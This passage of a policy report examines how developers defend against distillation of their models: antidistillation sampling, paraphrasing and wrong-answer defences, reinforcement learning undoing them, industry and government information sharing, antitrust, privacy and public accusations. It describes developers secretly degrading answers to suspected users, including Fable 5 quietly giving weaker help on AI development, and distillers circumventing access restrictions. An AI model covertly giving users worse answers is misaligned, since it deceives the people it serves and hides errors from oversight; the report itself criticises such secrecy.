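over all the proxies. The model used the scores to propose better instructions, and the process repeated. The researchers also tried adjusting the numerical representations of the text directly, but this risks producing changes that harm only the proxies and not the distiller's real student.

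The optimised instructions reduced student models' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent, while the teacher model's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy, apparently because they learned the corrupted reasoning better. This would help against companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which start with strong models.

Customers may still lose something even if the teacher model scores well, because accuracy only measures whether the answer is right. Someone who reads the rewritten steps to learn how to solve a problem may pick up the same bad habits as the student model. Developers that already hide their traces could avoid this only by hiding the rewritten ones too, but then distillers would not be collecting them.

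### Nine defences on three benchmarks

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of simpler defences. The teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answered 3,000 maths prompts, 3,000 coding prompts and 4,000 general requests. Jiang applied each defence to the same saved responses and trained a fresh student model, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the result. Jiang then tested each student on 500 competition maths problems, 164 Python problems and 80 conversations that another model scored out of 10. The student trained on unaltered responses scored 67.8 percent in maths, 91.5 percent in coding and 8.20 in conversation.

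| Defence | Versions | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing by another model | Light, medium and heavy | All scores within about 3% of the undefended student's |
| Deliberately wrong responses | 5%, 15% and 30% of responses | Conversation fell to 7.63 at 30%; maths and coding barely changed |
| Removing the reasoning | One | Maths fell to 31.4%; coding did not fall |
| Cutting off long responses | After 512 or 1,024 tokens | No substantial effect |

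Removing the reasoning was the only defence that made a large difference, and only in maths. Jiang suggests that code already contains the reasoning behind it, so removing the explanation takes little away. With the wrong-response defence at its highest setting, honest customers would get a wrong answer three times in ten, yet the student model scored 93.9 percent in coding, slightly higher than without the defence.

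Ma and colleagues also had a model rewrite the teacher's text, and their results probably differ from these because the instructions were different. Jiang's paraphraser had to restate the response correctly, whereas Ma and colleagues told their assistant to make it less useful for training. If only the wording changes, the student can still learn the same good steps.

Another weakness of Jiang's test is that the student was already a capable model. Jiang measured each defence by comparing students after training, but a defence can remove only the improvement that distillation provides. If that improvement was small, most defences would look useless. The low maths score may also mean that training on bare answers taught the student to stop working through problems, making it worse than it was before. A real distiller would notice the drop and discard that data, so the defence would protect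 the teacher's reasoning but leave the rival's model no worse than it started.

### Distillers who do more than copy

Jiang assumed that the distiller sends each prompt once and trains on whatever response it gets. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many requests the distiller can send, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use.

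One study tested antidistillation sampling on 5,231 school maths problems, using only strengths of the defence at which the teacher model still got at least 70 percent right. Ordinary cleaning of the collected text, which takes no extra requests, recovered much of the accuracy the student model had lost. When the distiller could send at least twice as many requests as it had problems, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three mildest of the five strengths. With one additional API feature and enough requests, recovery was nearly complete at all five. Anthropic has removed that feature from its recent models, but some other companies still offer it.

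Libon and colleagues argue that it is fair to assume a distiller can make extra requests, because the defence makes the teacher wrong more often. Honest customers will ask again when they get a bad answer, so the developer has to allow repeated requests, and a distiller can make them too.

In September 2026 Javaheri and colleagues found a more serious problem. Earlier studies had tested student models immediately after distillation, but companies usually train their models further with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on reasoning altered by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, then continued with reinforcement learning.

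| Fall in the teacher's own performance | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Worse than an undefended student | Almost the same |
| 30% | Worse than an undefended student | Almost the same |
| 86% | Worse than an undefended student | Still worse |

Under the two milder settings, the students ended up better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered reasoning had still helped them. The strongest setting held students back, but only because the teacher had become very bad at maths. The researchers think even a 10 percent loss would be too much for a commercial product.

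A short calculation shows why the damage can disappear. If a student solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time looks almost useless when tested once, but it has about a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make the right answer more common. A defence therefore has to stop the student from ever finding the solution, which is much harder than making the student unreliable.

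The same researchers tested the summaries that developers actually use. After reinforcement learning, student models trained only on what Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini return to customers did about as well as those trained on the two models' full hidden traces. Gemini Flash 3.6 gave similar results, though the researchers had no full traces from it for comparison.

The reinforcement-learning tests used only maths tasks and student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to a large coding agent. They still cast doubt on Anthropic's more encouraging test, which, as Javaheri and colleagues note, also measured its students before any reinforcement learning. Summaries remain somewhat useful because they make the distiller do extra work and help keep memorised passwords from leaking through a model's reasoning.

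### The advice to alter responses in secret

The agencies' joint advisory proposes stronger measures than any the large developers now say they use. According to Help Net Security, it suggests that developers vary their responses, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct answers by different routes or make the style inconsistent. Without notifying the operator, developers can also send a suspected operator's requests to a less capable model, or alter the responses once they have confirmed malicious distillation.

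Some of this advice would probably achieve little. Changing the style and route is similar to the paraphrasing that had no effect in Jiang's tests. Limiting the reasoning is more promising, at least for maths. Using a weaker model is also more promising, because a student model cannot learn skills that its teacher lacks. The agencies also recommend differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs. Researchers developed it to hide the influence of any one person's data while preserving general patterns, which are mostly what a distiller wants.

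Anthropic has already tried secret restrictions, though not against distillation. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent requests flagged for hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*). Fable would still handle requests for help developing frontier language models, but less effectively and without the user knowing, according to the system card (Anthropic's technical description of the model) quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or add a small set of specially trained weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

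Researchers objected strongly. Dean Ball, a policy writer, called the practice "shockingly hostile", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Anthropic apologised within a day or so for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, but *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that these requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal.

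Some of Anthropic's measures against distillation have been hidden. Libon and colleagues cite a March 2026 leak of Claude Code's source code, which showed that the API was quietly adding invented tools to the instructions in some sessions. A student model trained on those transcripts might learn to call tools that do not exist. This is a milder form of secrecy than deliberately giving a customer a worse answer.

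### Whether the secrecy is worth its cost

The best argument for secrecy is that an operator who sees which requests are refused can keep changing them until they work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that automated attacks depend on this feedback, and that a slightly worse answer is much harder to recognise than a refusal. An operator who does not notice the worse answers may also spend months and a lot of computing power training on bad data.

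Readers of the essay disagreed about whether a well-funded company would be fooled. One thought Chinese developers would identify the pattern within hours. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model at full strength would have nothing to compare it with. That reply is more convincing for a new model than for one the company has been using for weeks through thousands of accounts.

Wrongly suspected customers, who may outnumber the real distillers, are in a much worse position. A customer who loses an account at least knows it and can appeal, but one who is secretly given a weaker model may spend days looking for errors in their own work, and will keep paying for a product they are not receiving. Some grey-market sellers cheat their customers in the same way.

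Changing outputs secretly also deprives the developer of information. The LessWrong essay notes that complaints about mistaken refusals have helped Anthropic improve its classifiers, but users cannot complain about a mistake they cannot see. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the developer has quietly widened the restriction. Once customers know that secret changes are possible, even those the developer has never flagged have reason to doubt a disappointing answer.

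Putting errors into a distiller's outputs can harm other people, even when the developer has confirmed that the operator is distilling. Any errors that Anthropic put into the replies Moonshot relayed would have reached programmers who thought they were using Kimi. Many proxy services also mix a distiller's requests with those of students and hobbyists. These users may be breaking Anthropic's rules, but that hardly justifies giving them false information about a medicine or faulty security code.

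The agencies recognise part of the problem and advise developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. Developers can do this only if they know who those researchers and evaluators are, and some evaluators may prefer ordinary accounts so that they see what ordinary customers see. Visible restrictions also interfere with testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test the model because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, but those testers could at least find out that their results were incomplete.

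The research further weakens the case for secrecy. If a developer degrades its responses slightly, the effect on the student model may disappear once the distiller applies reinforcement learning. The effect of heavier degradation may last longer, but operators are more likely to notice it, and it does the most harm to anyone the developer has wrongly suspected. Substituting a weaker model avoids that dilemma, and telling the operator about the switch doesn't help the student learn more from Opus 4.8.

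Secret changes therefore seem defensible only briefly, and only against accounts that the developer has strong reason to believe carry only the distiller's requests. For merely suspicious accounts, a visible fallback limits what a distiller can collect and lets an innocent customer object.

### Zhipu's move to other models

A visible restriction can still push a distiller towards another model, as Fable's cyber safeguards did with Zhipu. Anthropic reports that, before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers needed a strong model to solve these challenges. After giving up on Fable, they used another American company's leading model to produce the solutions and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

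Fable's safeguards protected Fable, in a subject where Anthropic had good reason to restrict honest customers too, but how much they held Zhipu back depends on how much worse the other company's model was at the same challenges. If it could solve nearly all of them, Zhipu lost little more than some time. Anthropic has not published a comparison of the two models on those challenges, so the case is good evidence that the campaign moved to another model, but not that it became less useful to Zhipu.

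Anthropic created part of the gap by continuing to offer an older model with weaker protection. It now restricts customers from moving conversations or reasoning from its advanced models to less capable ones, which blocks one route to Fable's hidden reasoning. A distiller can still query the older model directly, and Anthropic cannot control the safeguards on other companies' models.

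## Sharing evidence with other developers and governments

Anthropic found that Zhipu had moved some of its work to another American company's model. Only that company could close Zhipu's accounts there, and it first had to know which accounts to look for. Developers have started to exchange this kind of information. So far, they and the US government have published plans and agreements, but very little about results.

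### What each company can see

CNAS sorts the evidence of a campaign into four kinds: what the user asks for, who holds the account, where the connection comes from, and how the account is used over time. A developer sees nearly all of this evidence when customers use its own API. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of the evidence.

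An aggregator such as OpenRouter knows which customer sent each request, but it has no duty to tell anyone and earns more by processing more requests. Some distillers run similar routing software themselves, so no outside company has records of who sent each request.

Splitting a campaign across platforms also makes each part harder to detect. If an operator had 2,000 accounts on a single platform with 50,000 accounts, they would make up 4 percent of the total. Spread evenly over four platforms of that size, they would make up 1 percent of each, too small a share for any of the detectors Khilar tested to pick up.

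### Following one indicator

An indicator gives the next developer something specific to search for. CNAS suggests copying the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange hashes of terrorist content. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same code, but recovering a long text from its code is practically impossible.

No developer appears to have published a real case from start to finish, so this example is invented:

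1. Developer A finds a pool of accounts that put the same long instruction in front of every request. Payment records confirm that the accounts belong together, and A bans them.
2. A calculates a hash of the instruction and adds it to a shared database, with the date and its level of confidence.
3. Developer B calculates hashes of the instructions in its own traffic and finds a match on 60 accounts.
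4. B reviews those accounts, uses their timing and payment details to find 240 more, and bans all 300.
5. B adds two payment cards to the database. A searches for them and discovers a reserve pool that it had missed.

With the 60 matched accounts, B can skip the hardest part of the search. These accounts are 20 percent of the pool, the same share that Khilar's timing method started with.

An ordinary hash changes completely if one character of the instruction changes, so developers would also need hashes that give similar codes for similar text. Hashes are also poor at hiding short pieces of data. The older and still common kind of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so sharing a hashed address more or less reveals the address, because a computer can hash every possible value and look for the match.

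Sharing indicators can also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly flags a law firm and three others ban it without checking, the firm loses four suppliers. Network addresses also change hands, so an old entry may point to an innocent customer. The receiving developer's own review protects against these errors, and so would an expiry date on each entry.

### The channels that exist

| Channel | Who takes part | What they have published | Known results |
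|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact between developers | Anthropic and unnamed partners | Partners had seen some of the same actors | Support for some of Anthropic's February attributions |
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | An agreement on what members may share | No figures |
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Privacy promises to customers | No figures |
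| US agencies | NSA, CISA, FBI | The joint advisory | Six companies named, but no count of bans that followed |

The Frontier Model Forum's founders gave it the job of sharing information about AI risks when they launched it in 2023. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a later agreement, signed by every member, to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and their dangerous abilities. The information about threats includes suspected actors and technical indicators. Only members receive the shared information.

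The Forum describes the agreement's scope as narrow and gives biological weapons and advanced hacking as example risks. A rival copying coding skills does not clearly fit that scope, although the agreement does cover unauthorized access to models. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms.

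Just Security points out that neither SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, nor any startup belongs to the Forum. The US agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled, so SpaceXAI may have evidence that the members lack. CNAS would include SpaceXAI, along with aggregators, which have a reason to cooperate because they need continued access to American models.

Cloud companies have made promises that limit what they can share. CNAS quotes Amazon's guarantee that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". But Anthropic could still send Amazon an indicator, and Amazon could search its own records and close the matching accounts without telling Anthropic who held them. The three big cloud companies already belong to the Forum, so they would not need a new organisation to do this.

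But they may be less eager than the developers. CNAS notes that they also offer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and that their contracts with developers can leave it unclear who is responsible for stopping a campaign.

### What the White House promised

Kratsios's memo of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, contained four promises. Some public steps since then correspond to them, at least loosely.

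| Promise in April | Later public steps |
|---|---|
| Tell American AI companies about foreign campaigns, including the tactics and actors | The joint advisory in September named six companies and described their methods |
| Help companies coordinate with one another | The advisory urged them to share more |
| Work with industry on good defensive practice | A June memorandum gave defence officials this task, and the advisory included advice on detection and altered responses |
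| Explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable | The State Department told diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a message to Beijing |

The government may also have briefed companies privately. The White House did not answer a request for details of its work with industry, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

The White House's June memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying, GovExec (2026) reported. The instruction does not show what the agencies have handed over.

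In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) thought the April promises were reasonable and would make some difference, but would not stop the campaigns. The promises reminded him of measures that had failed to stop Chinese theft of intellectual property over the previous 20 years. He seems right about sharing, because a shared indicator makes the next campaign more expensive, but a company that gains enough from distillation will still pay for new accounts.

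In its April memo, the government promised to help companies coordinate. In the third recommendation of their September joint advisory, the agencies instead asked model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to expand their own sharing and to include the government and allied nations in it, according to MeriTalk.

SecureWorld noted that the agencies did not specify who should convene this group or what legal protection its members would have. The Forum is the obvious candidate, but its members include no aggregators. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would convene industry on defensive cybersecurity, which is a broader subject.

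A public advisory is also a poor way to share indicators, because the operator can read it too. If the agencies had published a payment card number or a server address, the operator would have stopped using it. The most useful details need a private channel. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a voluntary, confidential channel from developers to the government. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the bill, unlike the memo, does not address sharing between developers.

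### Competition law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Competitors can use shared information to coordinate prices, and an agreement to refuse the same customer may be a boycott, but passing on a stolen card number has little to do with either.

Just Security expects courts to uphold narrow sharing of information about distillation under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But lawyers have to make that judgement case by case, and cautious ones will slow the sharing down. A company can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months, and by then the accounts involved will be gone. According to ICLE's summary, Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still unsure what they could lawfully share.

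Congress and the antitrust agencies have already solved a similar problem for sharing information about hacking. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and does not involve prices. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted such sharing from antitrust law.

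CNAS says distillation does not fit neatly within that exemption, because a distiller abuses a commercial service and needs no malware or break-in. The act was also due to expire on 30 September 2026. A draft bill released in June would extend it through fiscal 2035, but ArcaMax reported that a long renewal had stalled, partly because of political objections to CISA, the cybersecurity agency.

More general guidance is missing too. The Justice Department and the FTC have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for public comments on new guidance by 24 April 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). The deadline was one day after Kratsios promised to help companies coordinate. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for explicit protection for work on AI safety and security. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*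 reports that state attorneys general opposed fixed exemptions for information sharing and wanted to judge each arrangement as a whole.

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), and two representatives introduced it in the House. It would give AI companies an antitrust defence when they share threat information and coordinate to protect themselves. According to PolicyRisk, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security, and the Attorney General could still seek an injunction.

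This would help, but a company can use a defence of this kind only after it has been sued, so it still has to pay its lawyers. Joint bans could also remain risky. A similar amendment that Representative Bob Latta proposed in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) did not protect boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. If two developers agreed to cut off Alibaba, Alibaba could call it a boycott. A developer that receives an indicator, checks it and makes its own decision is much safer.

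Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had also tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. By then the subject had become mixed up with a different request from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a waiver that would let rivals develop safety standards together. PYMNTS described fears that this would strengthen the largest companies in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) attacked the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

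Those objections are stronger against joint standards, which can restrict what companies sell, than against sharing a list of fraudulent accounts. They still apply to the choice of who receives the list, because six large companies that warn one another will be better protected than a startup that is not warned.

### Customers' privacy

The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, restricts what service providers may disclose about their customers. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property", but CNAS considers it unsettled whether industry-wide sharing would qualify. A developer that discloses a customer's requests to help a rival protect itself is relying on a broad reading of the exception.

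The law restricts sharing the content of messages more than sharing account records. It generally lets a provider give account records to another private company but limits what the provider can voluntarily give the government. A developer may therefore find it easier to share a suspicious address with a competitor than with the NSA.

CNAS wants the Justice Department and the FTC to confirm that companies can exchange account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed requests. The exchange would exclude personal information about legitimate users. Hashed requests are the questionable item, because another company could use a hash, which is computed from the request's content, to test whether a customer sent a particular text.

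Content needs this protection even when the account is fraudulent. An intelligence agency would want the surveillance data and credentials in the requests that Moonshot relayed, for reasons unrelated to distillation.

### Secret intelligence and excluded developers

The NSA may be able to identify the company behind a proxy network when a developer cannot. But few AI companies have employees with security clearances or rooms for handling classified material. CNAS recommends that the government clear a small number of investigators at the main developers and cloud companies, and send everyone else unclassified summaries. The NSA already does something similar for defence contractors through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

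A classified tip is still awkward to use, because an investigator who closes an account on the basis of one may be unable to explain the decision to colleagues or to a customer who appeals. The developer can avoid some of this difficulty by using the tip as a reason to investigate, then acting on what it finds in its own logs.

Companies also need to know where a tip came from, because a suspicion that Anthropic reported to the FBI could come back to Anthropic through OpenAI and look like independent confirmation. Each entry in a shared database should therefore record which company first made the observation, even if members see only a code for it.

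Developers outside the United States get little from these arrangements. All six members of the Forum are American, and Kratsios promised intelligence only to American companies. The joint advisory mentions allied nations, so sharing could widen, but for now a developer in Europe or Japan with a capable model may learn of a campaign only from news reports that name the accused company. Distillers that lose access to American models would have good reason to try that developer's model next.

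The exclusion also deprives American developers of information. CNAS scanned the internet for the software that runs transfer stations and found unusually large concentrations in Hong Kong and Singapore. Hosting companies there may have the connection records that would link a proxy to its customers, but American developers cannot get those records by sharing only with one another.

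## When developers publish findings and name companies

Developers can warn one another privately, but between February and September 2026, a series of accusations from American developers and the US government became public, most of them naming Chinese companies. A published accusation can reach people a private warning would miss, such as a rival's customers. But readers mostly have to trust the accuser, because it doesn't release the underlying records.

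### What the main disclosures contained

| Disclosure (2026) | Named | Evidence shown | Who could check it | Reply from the accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI memo, 12 February | DeepSeek | Description of employees' accounts and code | OpenAI | No immediate response |
| Google report, 12 February | Nobody | Size and aim of one campaign | Google | Does not apply |
| Anthropic post, 23 February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Counts and a list of the kinds of evidence | Anthropic, and partners in some cases | No response |
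| White House memo, 23 April | No company | A reference to government information | Officials with access | Denial from China's government |
| Anthropic letter, 10 June | Alibaba | Counts and dates | Anthropic | No response |
| Joint advisory, 8 September | Six companies | Models and skills each company sought | Officials, and developers with their own logs | No response from the companies; denial from China's government |
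| Anthropic report, September | Seven companies | Counts, methods and examples | Anthropic | Moonshot declined to comment; no immediate response from DeepSeek or Xiaomi |

Nothing public suggests that any accuser asked a company for its side before publishing. Reporters did that afterwards.

OpenAI sent its memo to the House committee on China and released it publicly the same day, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. OpenAI had first raised the matter privately, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Taipei Times reported. According to The News International, OpenAI wrote that people using accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had found ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. OpenAI did not publish the code or account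 records that could confirm these claims.

Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming a culprit. Mahmood nevertheless cited Google's report in April when telling the same House committee that all major US AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies.

The White House memo also named no company. The State Department then sent its diplomats a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. Anthropic had accused the same three companies two months earlier, so the department may have been repeating Anthropic's finding rather than confirming it independently. In July the Trump administration publicly accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, and China rejected the claim, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic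 technology* (2026).

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, addressed the company's June letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and Bloomberg, not Anthropic, later made it public, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. The letter was dated the day before a committee hearing. For about two weeks, senators with influence over sanctions had an accusation that Alibaba may not have known about. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to give CNBC details, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

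The NSA, CISA and FBI issued the joint advisory to raise awareness of the campaigns, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed 18 American models for Moonshot alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could compare such lists with their own logs, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

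### What the named companies have said

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February post. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request made outside normal business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba did not respond to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that supported it.

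In the newspaper article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Tian said that distillation was common in the industry, that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms, and that Anthropic wanted to distract people from its own misuse of data. He did not address the 25,000 accounts. Anthropic also accused SenseTime less than three months later.

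DeepSeek had given a more specific answer before any of these disclosures. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that the underlying model had probably absorbed some chatbot-written text from the web. This answer denied OpenAI's original suspicion but did not cover the later campaigns against Claude.

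An accused company's silence is weak evidence of guilt. A press officer with a few hours to reply cannot check 12 million exchanges without knowing which accounts sent them. Alibaba does sue when a court can help it. The Pentagon put it on a list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, and Alibaba sued 15 days later. But Anthropic's letter was not a government decision that a judge could overturn. If Alibaba sued Anthropic for defamation in an American court, it would probably have to prove the accusation false and show Anthropic's lawyers its training records, so even an innocent company might prefer to keep quiet.

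### Why Anthropic named companies but not laboratories

Anthropic's September report is 145 pages long and covers far more than distillation. The company revealed more about the people it had caught in some kinds of cases than in others.

| Cases | What Anthropic identified | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Seven companies | Account details, the names of the proxy services |
| Biology | Some of the viruses | Scientists, institutions, countries |
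| Conventional weapons | Countries, and a few links to institutions | Most of the organisations |
| Dating apps | App names, web domains, a server address | The studio's name |

Anthropic said the people involved in the biology cases were working scientists. It did not claim that they intended harm, and it thought that identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. It also said it was withholding the biological agents, yet it named chikungunya, avian influenza and the orthopoxviruses. Naming them probably made it more important to withhold the countries, because few laboratories work with live orthopoxviruses under high containment, and the virus and country together might have identified the laboratory.

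Uncertainty does not explain the missing names. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic knew from the grant application that a military research institute would do the work.

In most of the report, Anthropic appears to name organisations it accuses of deliberate wrongdoing and protect individuals whose intentions it cannot judge. The February post fits this pattern, since Anthropic traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers but did not name them. However, Anthropic never states such a rule, and a simpler, more cynical explanation could be that it names its competitors.

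One of the weapons cases counts against the cynical reading. A user was building software to target air defences, with Taiwan in the test scenario, and Anthropic linked that user to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, which does not sell a rival to Claude. In another case, involving a proposal for an anti-torpedo system, Anthropic said it could not attribute the work to a specific organisation, which is a good reason not to name one.

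Neither rule explains why Anthropic withheld the name of the shell company that it says runs MiniMax's proxy service. The service's users have the most to gain from a warning, since Anthropic believes the service exists to collect their conversations. A journalist who had the name could also look up the company's directors and see which models it sells. Anthropic gave no reason for withholding it, but may have had legal advice against naming the company or an ongoing investigation.

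Anthropic named a company accused of copying coding skills but not a military institute that planned to make a virus spread more easily, which some readers will find strange. The difference is easier to defend because Anthropic also told government authorities about the platform the institute's virologists used. Officials can question an institute, or raise the matter with its government, without a press report, but Moonshot's customers had no other way to find out where their conversations had gone.

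### What a name adds to a warning

Anthropic hopes its findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns. The name of the company behind a campaign is the least useful part for this, because a developer can search for a repeated prompt or a payment card without knowing who used it. Anthropic published examples of the kinds of prompt used in the distillation campaigns, but no payment details or network addresses. For the dating apps, it published web domains and a server address, which anyone running a network could look for.

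Customers can act on a finding only if it names the company. A business that had pasted its code into Kimi needed to know that Moonshot was the company involved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, said that if Anthropic or an American competitor passed customers' requests to a rival in this way, it "would be a large privacy scandal". Privacy regulators would also need the company's name before they could open a case.

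Naming companies may also deter them, but there is little sign of that so far. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek in February, then reported much larger numbers for both in September. Anthropic did not say what period its February counts covered, and its detection may have improved, so the real growth is unknown. But if Anthropic identified the right companies, they did not stop. Xiaomi started its campaign in March, a few weeks after the February post. Alibaba's campaign ran for six weeks after the White House memo, as Anthropic told the senators.

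A company has more to fear from being named if it can lead to a penalty. According to Just Security, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Without a penalty, the harm seems small. Alibaba's American shares fell about 2.7 percent on the day the letter became public. Its Hong Kong shares fell 4.4 percent the next day, while an index of technology companies fell 1.6 percent. The letter may not account for all of that difference, because Alibaba had sued over the Pentagon's list that same week. One analyst expected little damage to the company's reputation.

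Naming a company also makes the accuser easier to hold to account. If officials blame unnamed entities in China, every Chinese developer falls under suspicion and none has a specific claim to deny. Anthropic's claim that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days could be shown to be false, which would embarrass Anthropic.

Lawmakers considering sanctions or chip controls can fairly expect to know which companies are involved. But people tend to state claims more firmly as they repeat them. Based on the February disclosures, Just Security wrote that it was "now clear" that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true, but the request counts in the disclosures don't show how much of those gains came from distillation.

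### What can go wrong

Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". But it mostly published its conclusions, so readers can't be more confident in the accusation than they are in Anthropic.

Anthropic also has a stake in its findings. It was preparing to go public when it released the September report, and cheaper models from the companies it accused could undercut it. In the June letter, it asked Congress to penalise Chinese developers responsible for distillation. These interests are a reason to want an outside check, but they do not make the accusations false. Most victims of fraud gain something from exposing it, and OpenAI and Google described similar activity.

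An accuser can be honest and still make a mistake. Suppose that "high confidence" means a 95 percent chance of being right, and that errors are independent. The chance that Anthropic is right about all seven companies is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

which leaves a 30 percent chance that it has wrongly accused at least one. If each accusation is 99 percent certain, that falls to about 7 percent. Anthropic has not published a figure, and the difference matters a great deal to a company facing sanctions.

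An accusation that is only partly right can also harm a company. Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence in Singapore, told CNBC that the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry. That ambiguity does little to excuse a campaign with thousands of false accounts, but it is a better defence for a company that bought transcripts. Anyone who sees SenseTime in a list of "distillation attacks" could easily assume that it ran false accounts too.

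Finally, the evidence that would persuade outsiders often shows operators what to fix. In February Anthropic disclosed that it had identified campaigns through request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. By September the agencies were describing automated removal of identifying metadata. The operators may have started that earlier, since OpenAI had complained of "obfuscated methods" before Anthropic's post appeared. Either way, explaining how an investigator found a company reveals far more about detection than naming the company does. An accuser protecting its methods therefore tends to publish the name and withhold the proof, which is the worst combination for anyone it has wrongly accused.

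### The argument about chips

Anthropic used the February post to argue for American export controls on advanced chips. It wrote that distillation lets Chinese developers close a gap that the controls should preserve, and that their progress makes the controls look useless when they are not. It added that extraction on this scale "requires access to advanced chips", which the controls can limit.

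Critics thought Anthropic may have timed its publication to build a case against Chinese companies acquiring more chips. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Rest of World that this was one possible reason, according to TechInformed. A House hearing the day after publication dealt with chip sales to China. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai object more broadly, because they see the White House memo and the developers' cooperation as a new round of technology controls in the name of preventing distillation.

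Anthropic can reasonably defend its timing. Dario Amodei had argued publicly for export controls since January 2025, so the company held that position before the distillation scandal. OpenAI and Google had made disclosures 11 days earlier, which gave Anthropic an ordinary reason to publish when it did. The merits of chip controls also don't affect whether MiniMax opened false accounts.

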